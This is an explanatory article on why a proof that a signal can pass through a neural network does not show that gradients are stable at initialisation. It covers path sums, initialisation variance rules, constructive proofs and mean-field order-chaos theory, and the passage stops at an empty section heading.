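# Expressive capacity and trainability in neural networks: why a proof that a signal can pass does not show that gradients are stable at initialisation

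## Neural networks, gradients and random starting weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Three properties of neural networks are easy to confuse. Expressive capacity, or expressivity, is the set of functions that a family of networks can compute under some choice of weights. Trainability is whether gradient-based training, the standard kind, reaches a low error on the training examples in reasonable time from the usual starting weights. Generalisation is how well a trained network does on examples it was not trained on.

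Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the expressive power of deep neural networks*, drew the distinction in almost these terms. They also objected to a common way of comparing designs, in which a theorist chooses weights by hand that let one design compute a specific function efficiently, then shows that another design cannot. Such a proof compares the designs only on that function and does not show what a typical network of either design does.

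Training can fail to find a solution that a network is able to express. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that training stalled at poor solutions only in networks with just enough connections to perform the task. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) separates trainability from generalisation. Networks that gradient descent can train efficiently did well on unseen points from a natural dataset but failed on unseen points from a random one, where there is no pattern to carry over.

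### From a layer to a gradient

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant to each entry (the bias b), and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each result:

hₖ = φ(zₖ), where zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Here h₀ is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and hₘ is the output of a network with m layers. Each entry of hₖ is the output of one unit, and the number of units is the layer's width. In older networks, φ was usually the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, or tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear φ, the network would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

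The loss E is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of the squared differences. The gradient is the list of derivatives of E with respect to the weights. Gradient descent changes each weight w by −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε, the learning rate, is a small positive number, then recalculates the gradient at the new weights and repeats. A weight barely changes if its derivative is close to zero, and changes so much that the step is useless if its derivative is enormous.

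Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, starting at the output and working back. The Jacobian of layer k, Jₖ, is the matrix of derivatives of each entry of hₖ with respect to each entry of hₖ₋₁. For the layer above, it is Wₖ with each row multiplied by the slope φ′ at the corresponding unit. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers, so the gradient that arrives at layer k is

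∂E/∂hₖ = ∂E/∂hₘ · Jₘ · Jₘ₋₁ · … · Jₖ₊₁

The derivatives for the weights of layer k need one more factor, which depends only on that layer's own slopes and inputs.

The same formula applies to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Rumelhart and colleagues unrolled such a network into a layered one, with one layer for each time step and the same weights in every layer. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio therefore wrote the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the state at an earlier time k as a product of t − k Jacobians in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012).

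### A product of a hundred factors

Suppose every layer has a single unit, so each Jacobian is one number. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000. Factors of 0.99 do little damage over a hundred layers, where their product is 0.37, but severe damage over a thousand, where it is 0.00004.

Gradients vanish when they shrink by large factors as they pass back through layers or time steps, and explode when they grow by large factors. Vanishing gradients are easy to miss in a recurrent network because the total gradient is a sum of contributions, one for each earlier time step, and the recent ones can stay large while the distant ones go to zero. The network keeps learning, but only from the recent past. Pascanu and colleagues describe the result as an inability to learn correlations between events far apart in time.

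For matrices, the counterpart of a factor's size is the norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If every Jacobian has norm λ, their product over d layers has norm at most λᵈ. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) gives this bound for both recurrent and graph networks. The bound proves that gradients vanish when λ is below 1. When λ is 1 or more, the bound does not determine whether they vanish, because one matrix may flatten the directions that the previous one stretches. For example, a matrix that keeps only the first coordinate of a vector and a matrix that keeps only the second both have norm 1, but their product is zero.

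Pascanu and colleagues' conditions for recurrent networks are one-sided in the same way. Let γ be the steepest slope of φ, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. If the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1/γ, gradients vanish. For gradients to explode it has to be above 1/γ, but that alone does not make them explode. (Their proof for the nonlinear case really bounds the norm of the matrix, which can be larger than its largest eigenvalue.)

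The chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* in an older edition of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* multiplies 100 random 4×4 matrices with standard normal entries. The entries of the product are around 10²³, and its printed rows are multiples of one another to at least four digits. When a gradient is multiplied by such a product, the result points in the same direction, up to sign, whatever the original gradient was, so nearly all the information in the gradient is lost as its size explodes.

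Each of these matrices multiplies the squared length of a vector by 4 on average, so over 100 matrices the root-mean-square length grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The growth in the textbook's draw was roughly a million times smaller, because a few rare, very large products dominate the average. The gap between a typical draw and the average narrows as layers get wider.

### Why the starting weights are random, and how large they are

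Training fails if every weight starts at the same value. Two units in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and receive the same gradient, so gradient descent gives them the same update and they stay identical. In a test on a layer of 16 units with constant weights, the current edition of Dive into Deep Learning reports that the largest difference between two units' gradients is 0.00. A layer of 256 units that starts this way acts as a single unit throughout training, however much 256 different units could express. Rumelhart and colleagues broke the symmetry by starting from small random weights, which in one example they drew uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3.

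Initialisation means the random distribution that supplies the starting weights, or one draw from it. Its most important setting is the variance. A unit adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the mean square of that sum is nσ² times the mean square of the inputs, so σ² = 1/n keeps the signal at the same size from one layer to the next. On the way back, each entry of the gradient is a sum over the layer's outputs, and the same argument asks for one over the number of outputs. The two demands conflict whenever a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise:

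σ² = 2/(nᵢₙ + nₒᵤₜ)

This is the Xavier rule, after Glorot's first name. Before it, researchers commonly drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. That distribution has variance 1/(3n), so it cuts the mean square to a third at every layer. In Glorot and Bengio's tanh networks, the average singular value of a layer's Jacobian (its average stretch over the different directions) was about 0.5 at initialisation with the older method and about 0.8 with the Xavier rule.

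The derivation assumes that φ is close to a straight line of slope 1 near zero, which suits tanh but not ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for half of a symmetric range of inputs, which halves the mean square of the signal going forward. Its slope is also zero for that half, which halves the mean square of the gradient going back. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, doubled the weight variance to compensate, giving the He rule σ² = 2/n, a standard deviation of √(2/n).

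Their experiments suggest roughly how much the signal can shrink before training fails. With ReLU, Xavier weights shrink the signal by a factor of √2 per layer relative to He weights. Over 22 layers the total factor is about 2,000, and a 22-layer image classifier still trained from Xavier weights, though it started learning later. Over 30 layers the factor is about 33,000, and a network of that depth stalled completely from Xavier weights but trained from He weights. Where both rules worked, the final results were nearly the same. A 14-layer network had an error rate of 33.90% with Xavier weights and 33.82% with He weights.

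Dive into Deep Learning repeats the comparison on a smaller scale, using a network with ten hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each that learns to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. The gradient figures below come from a network of the same depth and width with random inputs.

| Starting weights | Mean square of the gradient at layer 1 | Accuracy after ten passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
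| Standard deviation 0.01 in every layer | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 10%, the level of guessing |
| Xavier rule | about 0.002 | 81–85% |
| He rule | 0.8–1.2 | 85–87% |

The ranges cover four software versions of the experiment, each run once, and the two rules tied at 85% in one of them. With a gradient more than 20 times smaller at the first layer, this network trained slowly at first and perhaps lost a few points of accuracy, so rough stability is enough at ten layers.

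These variance calculations describe the network before its first update. Glorot and Bengio found that under the older initialisation, gradients at first shrank towards the input, but this pattern reversed very quickly once training began. They warned that simple variance calculations no longer apply at that stage because the weights then depend on the data. Deep networks therefore also rely on methods that act throughout training, such as normalisation layers, which rescale the signal at every step, and residual connections, which give it a path around each layer. Mean-field theory extends the variance calculation to very wide random networks.

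Large language models follow the two rules only loosely. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) says that transformers, the architecture behind these models, are usually initialised in a fairly ad hoc way, from a plain or truncated normal distribution. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) draws every parameter with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is the Xavier value for a layer with 2,500 inputs and 2,500 outputs. The paper compares candidate schemes by the size of activations and gradients across layers. In its test, a score for sudden spikes in the gradient fell from 0.40 to 0.03 after the change. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) also accounts for depth, using a standard deviation of √(1/(2dL)) for width d and L layers. After 102 billion tokens of training, a model initialised this way did better than one with larger, more traditional starting weights.

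### Three ways to move information between positions

Many tasks involve a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and the output at one position may depend on an input far away. Architectures differ in how they carry information from that input to that output.

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it once per position: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input at position t. Information from position 1 reaches position 100 through 99 updates, and everything worth keeping has to fit in the hidden state along the way. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this constraint as a bottleneck separate from vanishing gradients. Because every update uses the same weights, if the gradient is scaled by a factor slightly below 1 at one step, a similar factor tends to recur at the next.

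In a convolutional network, each output of a layer depends on a small window of neighbouring inputs, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. He and colleagues' image networks use windows a few pixels wide. For a 3×3 window over 64 channels (64 numbers per pixel), a unit has 9 × 64 = 576 inputs, and the He rule gives the starting weights a standard deviation of 0.059. One layer connects only close neighbours, so connecting distant inputs takes many layers. In a sequence, a window of three positions moves information one position per layer, so information needs 99 layers to travel from position 1 to position 100. Dilated convolutions, whose windows have gaps, reduce the number of layers to roughly the logarithm of the distance, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Attention Is All You Need*.

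Attention, the mechanism on which Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer, connects all positions within one layer. Learned weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is the score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive numbers αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In models that generate text, a mask restricts the average to the current and earlier positions. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over 64 entries has variance 64, and scores that large can push softmax into a range where its derivatives are tiny. Vaswani and colleagues therefore divide each score by the square root of the number of entries, here 8, which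 restores the variance to 1.

### A signal that can pass and a gradient that does

A chain of 100 single-unit layers with no nonlinearity and no biases passes its input unchanged to the far end if every weight is 1. This is an existence result, meaning a theorem that some weights, or some route through the connections, achieve a stated behaviour. Gradient descent, however, starts from randomly drawn weights. If their typical size is 0.9, the gradient at the first layer is about 0.00003 of the gradient at the last, even though the route still exists and weights of 1 are still possible in principle.

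An average-case guarantee gives the mean or typical value of a quantity over random weights and inputs. Gradient stability is an average-case property: gradients must have a workable size at every depth or distance and vary only moderately from one random draw to another. The question for recurrent, convolutional and attention networks is whether a proof that a signal can pass is any evidence that gradients are stable at initialisation and, if not, what kind of proof or measurement would be.

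## What a theorem about a signal path asserts, and what it leaves open

Theorems about how far a signal can travel in a network differ mainly in their quantifiers, which may be "there is", "for every" or "with high probability". Let W be all the weights, x the data fed to the network, and J(W, x) the derivative of one output, q, with respect to one input, p. Results in this field make one of five claims.

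| Claim | Statement with its quantifiers |
|---|---|
| A path exists | The network's diagram contains a chain of connections from p to q. Weights and data play no part. |
| Suitable weights exist | There is a W for which q responds to p in a stated way, usually for every x. |
| A bound covers all weights of some kind | For every W that meets a stated condition, and for every x, J(W, x) or the norm of the whole Jacobian is at most (or at least) a stated size. |
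| Gradients are stable at initialisation | If W comes from the starting distribution and x is typical, J(W, x) has a workable size with probability at least 1 − δ. |
| Training succeeds | If W comes from the starting distribution, gradient descent brings the loss below ε within T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. |

The first two are existence results. The LogSparse theorem, about a form of attention with few connections, is a claim that a path exists.

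Most of the valid implications run from the bottom of the table to the top. If training succeeds on a task that is impossible without p, then suitable weights exist, because training has found some. If gradients are stable with any probability above zero, then at least one W makes q respond to p, though the response may not be the kind a theorem is about, such as an exact copy. If q responds to p under any weights, there is a path. However, successful training does not imply stable gradients. He and colleagues' 22-layer classifier trained successfully from weights that shrank the signal about 2,000-fold. An upper bound on the gradient does not imply a path, because a derivative that is always zero satisfies the bound.

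From top to bottom, only the step from a path to suitable weights holds, and only in a weak form.

### The derivative as a sum over paths

Multiplying out the chain rule's product of Jacobians gives one term for each route from p to q:

∂hₘ[q]/∂h₀[p] = Σ_γ Πₖ Wₖ[γₖ, γₖ₋₁] · φ′(zₖ[γₖ])

Each path γ picks one unit γₖ in every layer, starting at γ₀ = p and ending at γₘ = q. Its term is the product of the weights along the path and the slopes of φ at the units it passes through. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) defines these path sums for linear networks, where every slope is 1. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, starts from the same sum for ReLU networks, where the slope is 1 if a unit is on and 0 if it is off. A path therefore contributes only when all its units are on.

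If there is no path, the sum has no terms and the derivative is exactly zero for every input and every choice of weights. For example, a stack of 50 convolutional layers with windows of three positions cannot connect position 1 to position 100, whatever the initialisation or optimiser. The best reason to check for paths is to detect this certain failure, which is the only one that finding a path rules out. A short path is still better than a long one because its term has fewer factors that could make it vanish or explode.

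A path theorem guarantees only that the sum has at least one term, and that this term can be non-zero. In a linear network it is easy to find weights that make the whole sum non-zero too: set every weight on the path to 1 and every other weight to 0. (Where layers or positions share weights, make all the weights positive, so that nothing cancels.)

If a linear network has a path from p to q and its weights are drawn from any continuous distribution, the derivative is non-zero with probability 1. This is because the derivative is a polynomial in the weights, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) relies on a similar fact, that the set of singular weight matrices has measure zero. However, a non-zero derivative can still be as small as 10⁻²⁸. ReLU networks lack even the guarantee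 that the derivative is almost surely non-zero. In a chain of 100 single ReLU units with symmetric random weights, each unit is on with probability one half, so the derivative is non-zero with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

The size of the derivative depends on how the terms add up. Suppose a network has ten layers of ReLU units, with 100 inputs and 100 units in every layer. A path from p to q passes through one of 100 units in each of nine intermediate layers, so there are 10¹⁸ paths. Under He initialisation, each weight has mean square 2/100 and each unit is on half the time, so each layer multiplies a term's mean square by 1/100. Over ten layers, the root-mean-square size of one term is 10⁻¹⁰, and the gradient would look too small to be useful if we knew only that this one term existed.

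But the terms have random signs, and N such terms add up to about √N times the size of one. Here √N is 10⁹, so the derivative has a root-mean-square size of 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1. This agrees with Hanin's result that the mean square of a Jacobian entry is one over the number of inputs, whatever the depth. The proof expands the square of the sum into pairs of paths. If the two paths in a pair differ, at least one weight appears in their product only once, and because that weight is as likely to be negative as positive, the pair averages to zero. Only the N pairs of a path with itself contribute to the mean square. In a ReLU network the weight also affects whether a unit is on, so Hanin needs an extra lemma to show that the average is still zero.

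If these weights kept their sizes but were all positive, then with positive inputs and no biases, every unit would be on, no terms would cancel, and the derivative would be about 3 × 10⁸. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) draws the same contrast with a model from statistical physics, in which positive weights make the sum over paths grow exponentially with depth.

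So the same 10¹⁸ paths can give a derivative of 0.1 or of 300 million, and a single surviving path might give 10⁻¹⁰. The derivative depends on the number of paths, the variance of the weights and the correlation between their signs, and a theorem that at least one path exists determines none of these. The number of paths can also vary within one network. In a convolutional network, many more paths lead to an output from the middle of its window than from the edge.

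### A chain that copies its input

A wider version of the chain of single units with weights of 1 has 100 linear layers of n units each, with no biases and with the identity as every weight matrix. This network also copies its input exactly, and its Jacobian is the identity matrix. Among the n⁹⁹ paths from a unit to its own copy in the last layer, one has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. This proves that a linear network can carry a signal and a gradient through 100 layers without loss, and the same weights work for a million layers.

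For square layers, the Xavier rule draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Hanin and Nica give the exact distribution of the output's length under this rule. For an input of length 1, the squared length of the output is a product of 100 independent factors, each a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom divided by n. Every factor has mean 1, so the mean squared length is 1 at every width, but a typical draw can differ from that mean. The figures below, calculated from the formula, give the typical length as the geometric mean, with a range of one standard deviation either way on a logarithmic scale.

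| Units per layer | Typical length of the output | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4 × 10⁻³³ to 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0005 to 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.30 to 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 1.19 |

A gradient passing back through the same matrices has the same distribution of lengths, because the transpose of a square Gaussian matrix is also a Gaussian matrix. The identity solution is available in every row of the table, but in the first row a gradient from the output vanishes long before it reaches the input, while in the last row it arrives almost intact.

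In the last row, at a width of 1,000, the random network preserves length well but does not copy its input, so this row is not evidence for the identity solution either. Each input unit influences every output unit about equally, including its own counterpart, with a root-mean-square derivative of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Random initialisation is also extremely unlikely to produce weights near the identity. With 100 units per layer, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a diagonal entry of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. The network has 10,000 diagonal entries, and the chance that all of them exceed 0.9 is about 10 to the power −190,000. The identity solution is far outside the region where the random weights fall, so it does not show how gradients behave at initialisation.

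### What a constructive proof gives

Most existence theorems about networks have constructive proofs, in which the author writes down a set of weights and checks that the network then does what the theorem says. Such a set of weights is enough to show expressivity. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) points out that expressivity does not require that anyone could discover the function from data.

*Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) is a good example because its weights are explicit and tested. A Horn program is a list of rules such as "if A and B hold, then C holds", and running it means applying the rules until nothing new follows. Mejri defines a differentiable operator and proves that, with the right parameters, repeating it reproduces the conclusions of any such program (for a limited but usually very large number of repetitions). Each pair of a rule and a fact has a switch, the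 sigmoid of an adjustable number. Mejri sets this number to +10 if the fact is one of the rule's conditions and to −10 if not. Another set of numbers, set to 20 or 0, directs each rule to its conclusion. The operator made no errors in 2,000 test cases on four programs.

These weights are large, but they tolerate some noise. The biggest program had 504 facts and 648 rules, which gives 326,592 switches. When Mejri added random noise to the weights behind these switches, accuracy stayed at 100% up to a standard deviation of 2, then fell to 18% at 2.5. Even with this tolerance, a random start is unlikely to land close enough to the solution. If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that all the signs match the construction is 2⁻³²⁶⁵⁹², or about 10⁻⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

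The construction also makes gradients very small. At +10 or −10 the slope of the sigmoid is 0.000045, about 5,500 times smaller than at zero, so a switch that is firmly in the wrong position receives almost no gradient to correct it. Replacing some of the sigmoids with functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs would strengthen the theorem by removing the limit on the number of repetitions. Mejri considered this but kept the sigmoids, partly because the derivatives of the replacement vanish at the boundary, which would obstruct gradient-based learning.

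Other constructions need exact relations between moderate weights. In *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2026) builds ReLU networks whose outputs form shapes with a chosen number of holes. One building block is the absolute value |x − a|, which Beshkov makes from two units with weights 1 and −1 and biases −a and a. If the initial weights and biases are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of such an exact match is zero, and the theorem does not cover approximate matches.

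Training may still succeed despite these tiny probabilities. A constructive proof needs only one solution that is easy to verify, and a network may have a vast number of others. When Mejri trained the operator by gradient descent, the parameters ended up far from the constructed ones, yet accuracy on unfamiliar examples could still be substantial. In a section headed "What this paper does not prove", Mejri writes that "Expressivity is a necessary but not sufficient condition for learnability." *Observable-Level Expressivity in Fixed-Readout Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) includes a similarly direct caveat about its own theorems: "Nothing here addresses whether gradient-based optimization finds the parameters".

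Sometimes a separate experiment shows that training succeeds where a proof shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) first proves that a transformer's weights can be set to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It then reports training a small transformer, with about 4,000 parameters, from random weights to predict single steps of five simple machines, such as one that adds 1 to a binary number. All five runs reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples within four passes through the data. The paper concludes that gradient descent finds the constructed weights, but the results don't establish this, because quite different weights could also give perfect accuracy. The experiment does show that training succeeds on these five tasks, which the existence proof could not. In other cases, training can fail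 even though suitable weights exist. ReLU networks of modest size can compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn every function of this kind in a polynomial number of steps.

An average-case result about random networks, rather than constructed ones, can also fail to show that gradients are stable. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) pass a curve through a random network and prove that its expected length can grow exponentially with depth, which they link to the complexity of the function the network computes. With layers of 100 units, no biases and a weight variance of 16/100, the factor in their lower bound is 1.96 per layer. The Jacobian of each layer stretches the curve's direction vectors, and their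 new lengths determine the length of the curve, so a curve that nearly doubles in length at every layer is a sign of exploding gradients. Raghu and colleagues note that such a network is very sensitive to small disturbances, and in their experiments, training networks initialised with large weights made the curves shorter.

### Bounds that hold for every W

Most bounds that cover all weights of some kind address only vanishing gradients or only exploding ones. Pascanu and colleagues' condition, for example, addresses only vanishing gradients. Such bounds still look much closer to a guarantee of stability than a proof that a signal can pass, because they include whatever weights the random draw produces.

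*Gated QKAN-FWP* (2026) describes a sequence model that multiplies its stored memory at each step by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1. The derivative of the memory with respect to an old entry is a product of gates, so its norm cannot exceed 1 for any weights, and gradients along the time axis cannot explode. They can still vanish if the gates stay small, as the paper points out. Gates of one half would reduce the gradient by a factor of about a thousand in ten steps.

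Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, prove a lower bound on the norm of the Jacobian M between any two layers. They derive their layers from the equations of motion of a frictionless physical system, so M satisfies MᵀQM = Q for a fixed non-zero matrix Q. Taking norms gives ‖Q‖ ≤ ‖M‖²‖Q‖, so the norm of M is at least 1 at every depth and for every choice of weights. But the norm measures only how much M stretches the direction it stretches most, and a gradient that points in another direction may still shrink. Gradients can also explode. Galimberti and colleagues construct an example of this and propose adding a penalty to the loss to control it.

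A bound of this kind establishes stable gradients only if it has both upper and lower limits and the starting distribution nearly always meets the condition. Linear networks whose weight matrices all start orthogonal satisfy both requirements. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so the Jacobian preserves the length of every gradient exactly, at any width and depth.

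### From a stable start to successful training

Results about stability at initialisation also have limits, which mostly come from the order of the quantifiers. A typical lemma, in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), takes Gaussian weights with variance s²/n in a layer with n inputs, fixes the number of layers L, and lets the widths grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. For all sufficiently large d, the norm of the product of all the layers after the first is within constant factors of s to the power L − 1, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d. With s = 1, the norm neither vanishes nor explodes. But the depth is fixed before the width is made large enough, so the lemma does not guarantee stability for a network with 100 layers of 10 units each, where the typical length in the table above was 0.006. Hanin and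 Nica show that letting the width go to infinity before the depth gives a different answer from letting the depth go to infinity first.

Even a proof of a stable start does not imply that training succeeds. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studies a chain of k single linear units, whose output for an input of 1 is the product of its weights. If the desired output is −1, one solution is to set one weight to −1 and the others to 1. But with Xavier initialisation, the gradient at the start is exponentially small in k, and gradient descent almost always needs exponentially many steps.

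Starting every weight close to 1 gives the product and the gradient an ordinary size, but gradient descent still needs a number of steps exponential in k. To reach −1 the product has to pass through zero, so at first all the weights decrease together. Once they are slightly below 1, the product and the gradient are both close to zero, and the network makes almost no progress until one weight turns negative. Shamir also mentions the one-unit version of an orthogonal start, in which each weight is either 1 or −1. Every factor in the gradient then has a size of exactly 1, which is as stable as gradients can be. But in half of all random draws the product starts with the wrong sign, and gradient descent with small steps then never reaches the target.

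Wider layers remove this obstacle. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) proves that training from random orthogonal matrices succeeds with high probability once the width exceeds a threshold that depends on the data and the target but not on the depth. With a suitable learning rate, the loss falls by a constant fraction at every step, about as fast as in ordinary linear regression with a single layer. The proof shows that the products of the matrices stay close to length-preserving throughout training, not only at the start, and uses this to establish that training succeeds.

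Hu and colleagues prove the opposite for narrow networks with Gaussian weights. If the width is smaller than the depth L by a factor of at least some fixed power of L, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the squared size of the target outputs for a number of steps exponential in a power of L. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) had already proved that Gaussian networks train in polynomial time when their width is more than proportional to their depth.

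## How gradient size is calculated in a network with random weights

Mean-field theory calculates how signals and gradients change from layer to layer in a very wide random network. The calculation needs only the nonlinearity φ and the variances of the weights and biases. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) worked out how inputs travel forward through the network. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) added gradients to the theory and tested its predictions by training networks.

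Suppose every layer has n units, each weight is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance V/n, and each bias has mean 0 and variance B. For layers of equal width, the Xavier rule sets V = 1 and the He rule sets V = 2. Under both rules, biases usually start at zero (B = 0).

### One input, two inputs and the gradient

Before a unit applies φ, it adds up n random terms. When n is large, these sums follow a normal distribution with mean 0 across the units of a layer, so a single number, their variance qₖ, describes layer k:

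qₖ = V · ⟨φ(√qₖ₋₁ g)²⟩ + B

Here g is a standard normal variable and the angle brackets mean an average over g. For tanh, q settles at a value q* that does not depend on the length of the input. In Poole and colleagues' calculations, this often happens within four layers. With no biases and V below 1, q* is zero, so the signal dies out.

A network also has to tell inputs apart. Let cₖ be the correlation between the sums that two different inputs produce in layer k. Once both inputs have settled at q*, the correlation follows its own recursion:

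cₖ = (V · ⟨φ(u)φ(v)⟩ + B) / q*

where u and v are normal variables with variance q* and correlation cₖ₋₁. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. Nearly identical inputs may merge or separate, depending on the slope of the recursion at c = 1:

χ = V · ⟨φ′(√q* g)²⟩

If the correlation in one layer is 1 − ε for some small ε, it is about 1 − χε in the next.

The gradient's size depends on the same number, χ. As the gradient passes back through a layer, the weights multiply its mean square by V, as in the variance calculation that led to the Xavier rule, and the slopes multiply it by the average of φ′². The mean square therefore changes by a factor of χ per layer, and the gradient's typical size changes by √χ. This argument treats the weights as independent of the signals that determine the slopes, although the same weights produced those signals. Schoenholz and colleagues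 adopt this as an approximation and check it by experiment.

For ReLU, the slope is 1 for half the units and 0 for the rest, so χ = V/2. The He rule sets V = 2, which gives χ = 1. For tanh with V = 0.9 and no biases, the signal shrinks towards zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so χ = 0.9.

### Order, chaos and the depth scale

Schoenholz and colleagues distinguish two phases. In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, all inputs become more alike with depth and gradients vanish. These effects occur together because the derivative is small when a change to the input barely changes the output. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, small differences between inputs grow until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1, and gradients explode.

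The boundary at χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. For tanh it is a curve, because a larger V can be paired with a larger B. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) used two points on this curve, (V, B) = (1.05, 0.00002) and (2, 0.104). For ReLU the boundary is a single point, V = 2 and B = 0, which is the He rule.

On the boundary, gradients can't change exponentially with depth, but they can still change more slowly. For tanh with the Xavier rule and no biases, the recursion gives a variance of about 1/(2k) at layer k. The slopes of tanh are therefore slightly below 1, and the gradient's mean square is multiplied by about 1 − 1/k at that layer. Over L layers, the product of these factors is proportional to 1/L, which is manageable in a network of 100 layers.

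Away from the boundary, the depth scale

ξ = −1/log χ

is the number of layers over which the mean square of the gradient falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. With χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers. (In the chaotic phase ξ is negative, and its size is the distance over which the mean square grows by a factor of e.) In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over the same distance. Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks trained if they were no deeper than about six times the depth scale for correlations. For χ = 0.9 the limit is about 57 layers, at which depth the mean square of the gradient has fallen 400-fold and its size 20-fold. For χ = 0.99 the limit is about 600 layers.

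### How Schoenholz and colleagues tested the theory

In their first test, Schoenholz and colleagues computed the gradient at every layer of untrained random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The gradient's squared length changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, vanishing in the ordered phase and exploding in the chaotic one. The measured depth scales matched the theory well except near the boundary between the two phases. The researchers attribute most of this deviation to the networks' finite width.

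Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with V between 1 and 4 and B = 0.05, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The region of successful training followed the curve of six depth scales on both datasets, with two optimisers and training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. They observed the factor of six but did not derive it, and say it would be interesting to understand.

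A further experiment used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, to separate the effect of gradient size from that of the correlation between inputs. Dropout changes the size of signals and gradients in the same way as a slight increase in V, so gradients can still have a stable size. But two copies of the same input now pass through different random selections of units and drift apart, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point, and the depth scale for correlations is finite for every V. Very deep networks would still train near the old boundary if only gradient size mattered, but switching off 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers. The depth scale for correlations predicted the trainable region accurately. Gradients of a stable size are therefore not enough for training if the network cannot carry the relations between inputs through its layers.

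The rule of six depth scales does not apply to ReLU. A ReLU network with Xavier weights has χ = 1/2 and ξ = 1.4, so the rule would limit trainable depth to about nine layers, but He and colleagues trained a 22-layer classifier from such weights. Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their framework because its outputs are unbounded and q may have no fixed point. In a ReLU network without biases, smaller weights shrink every signal by the same factor and leave the correlations between inputs unchanged, which may be why the classifier could still learn.

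### Complex functions with exploding gradients

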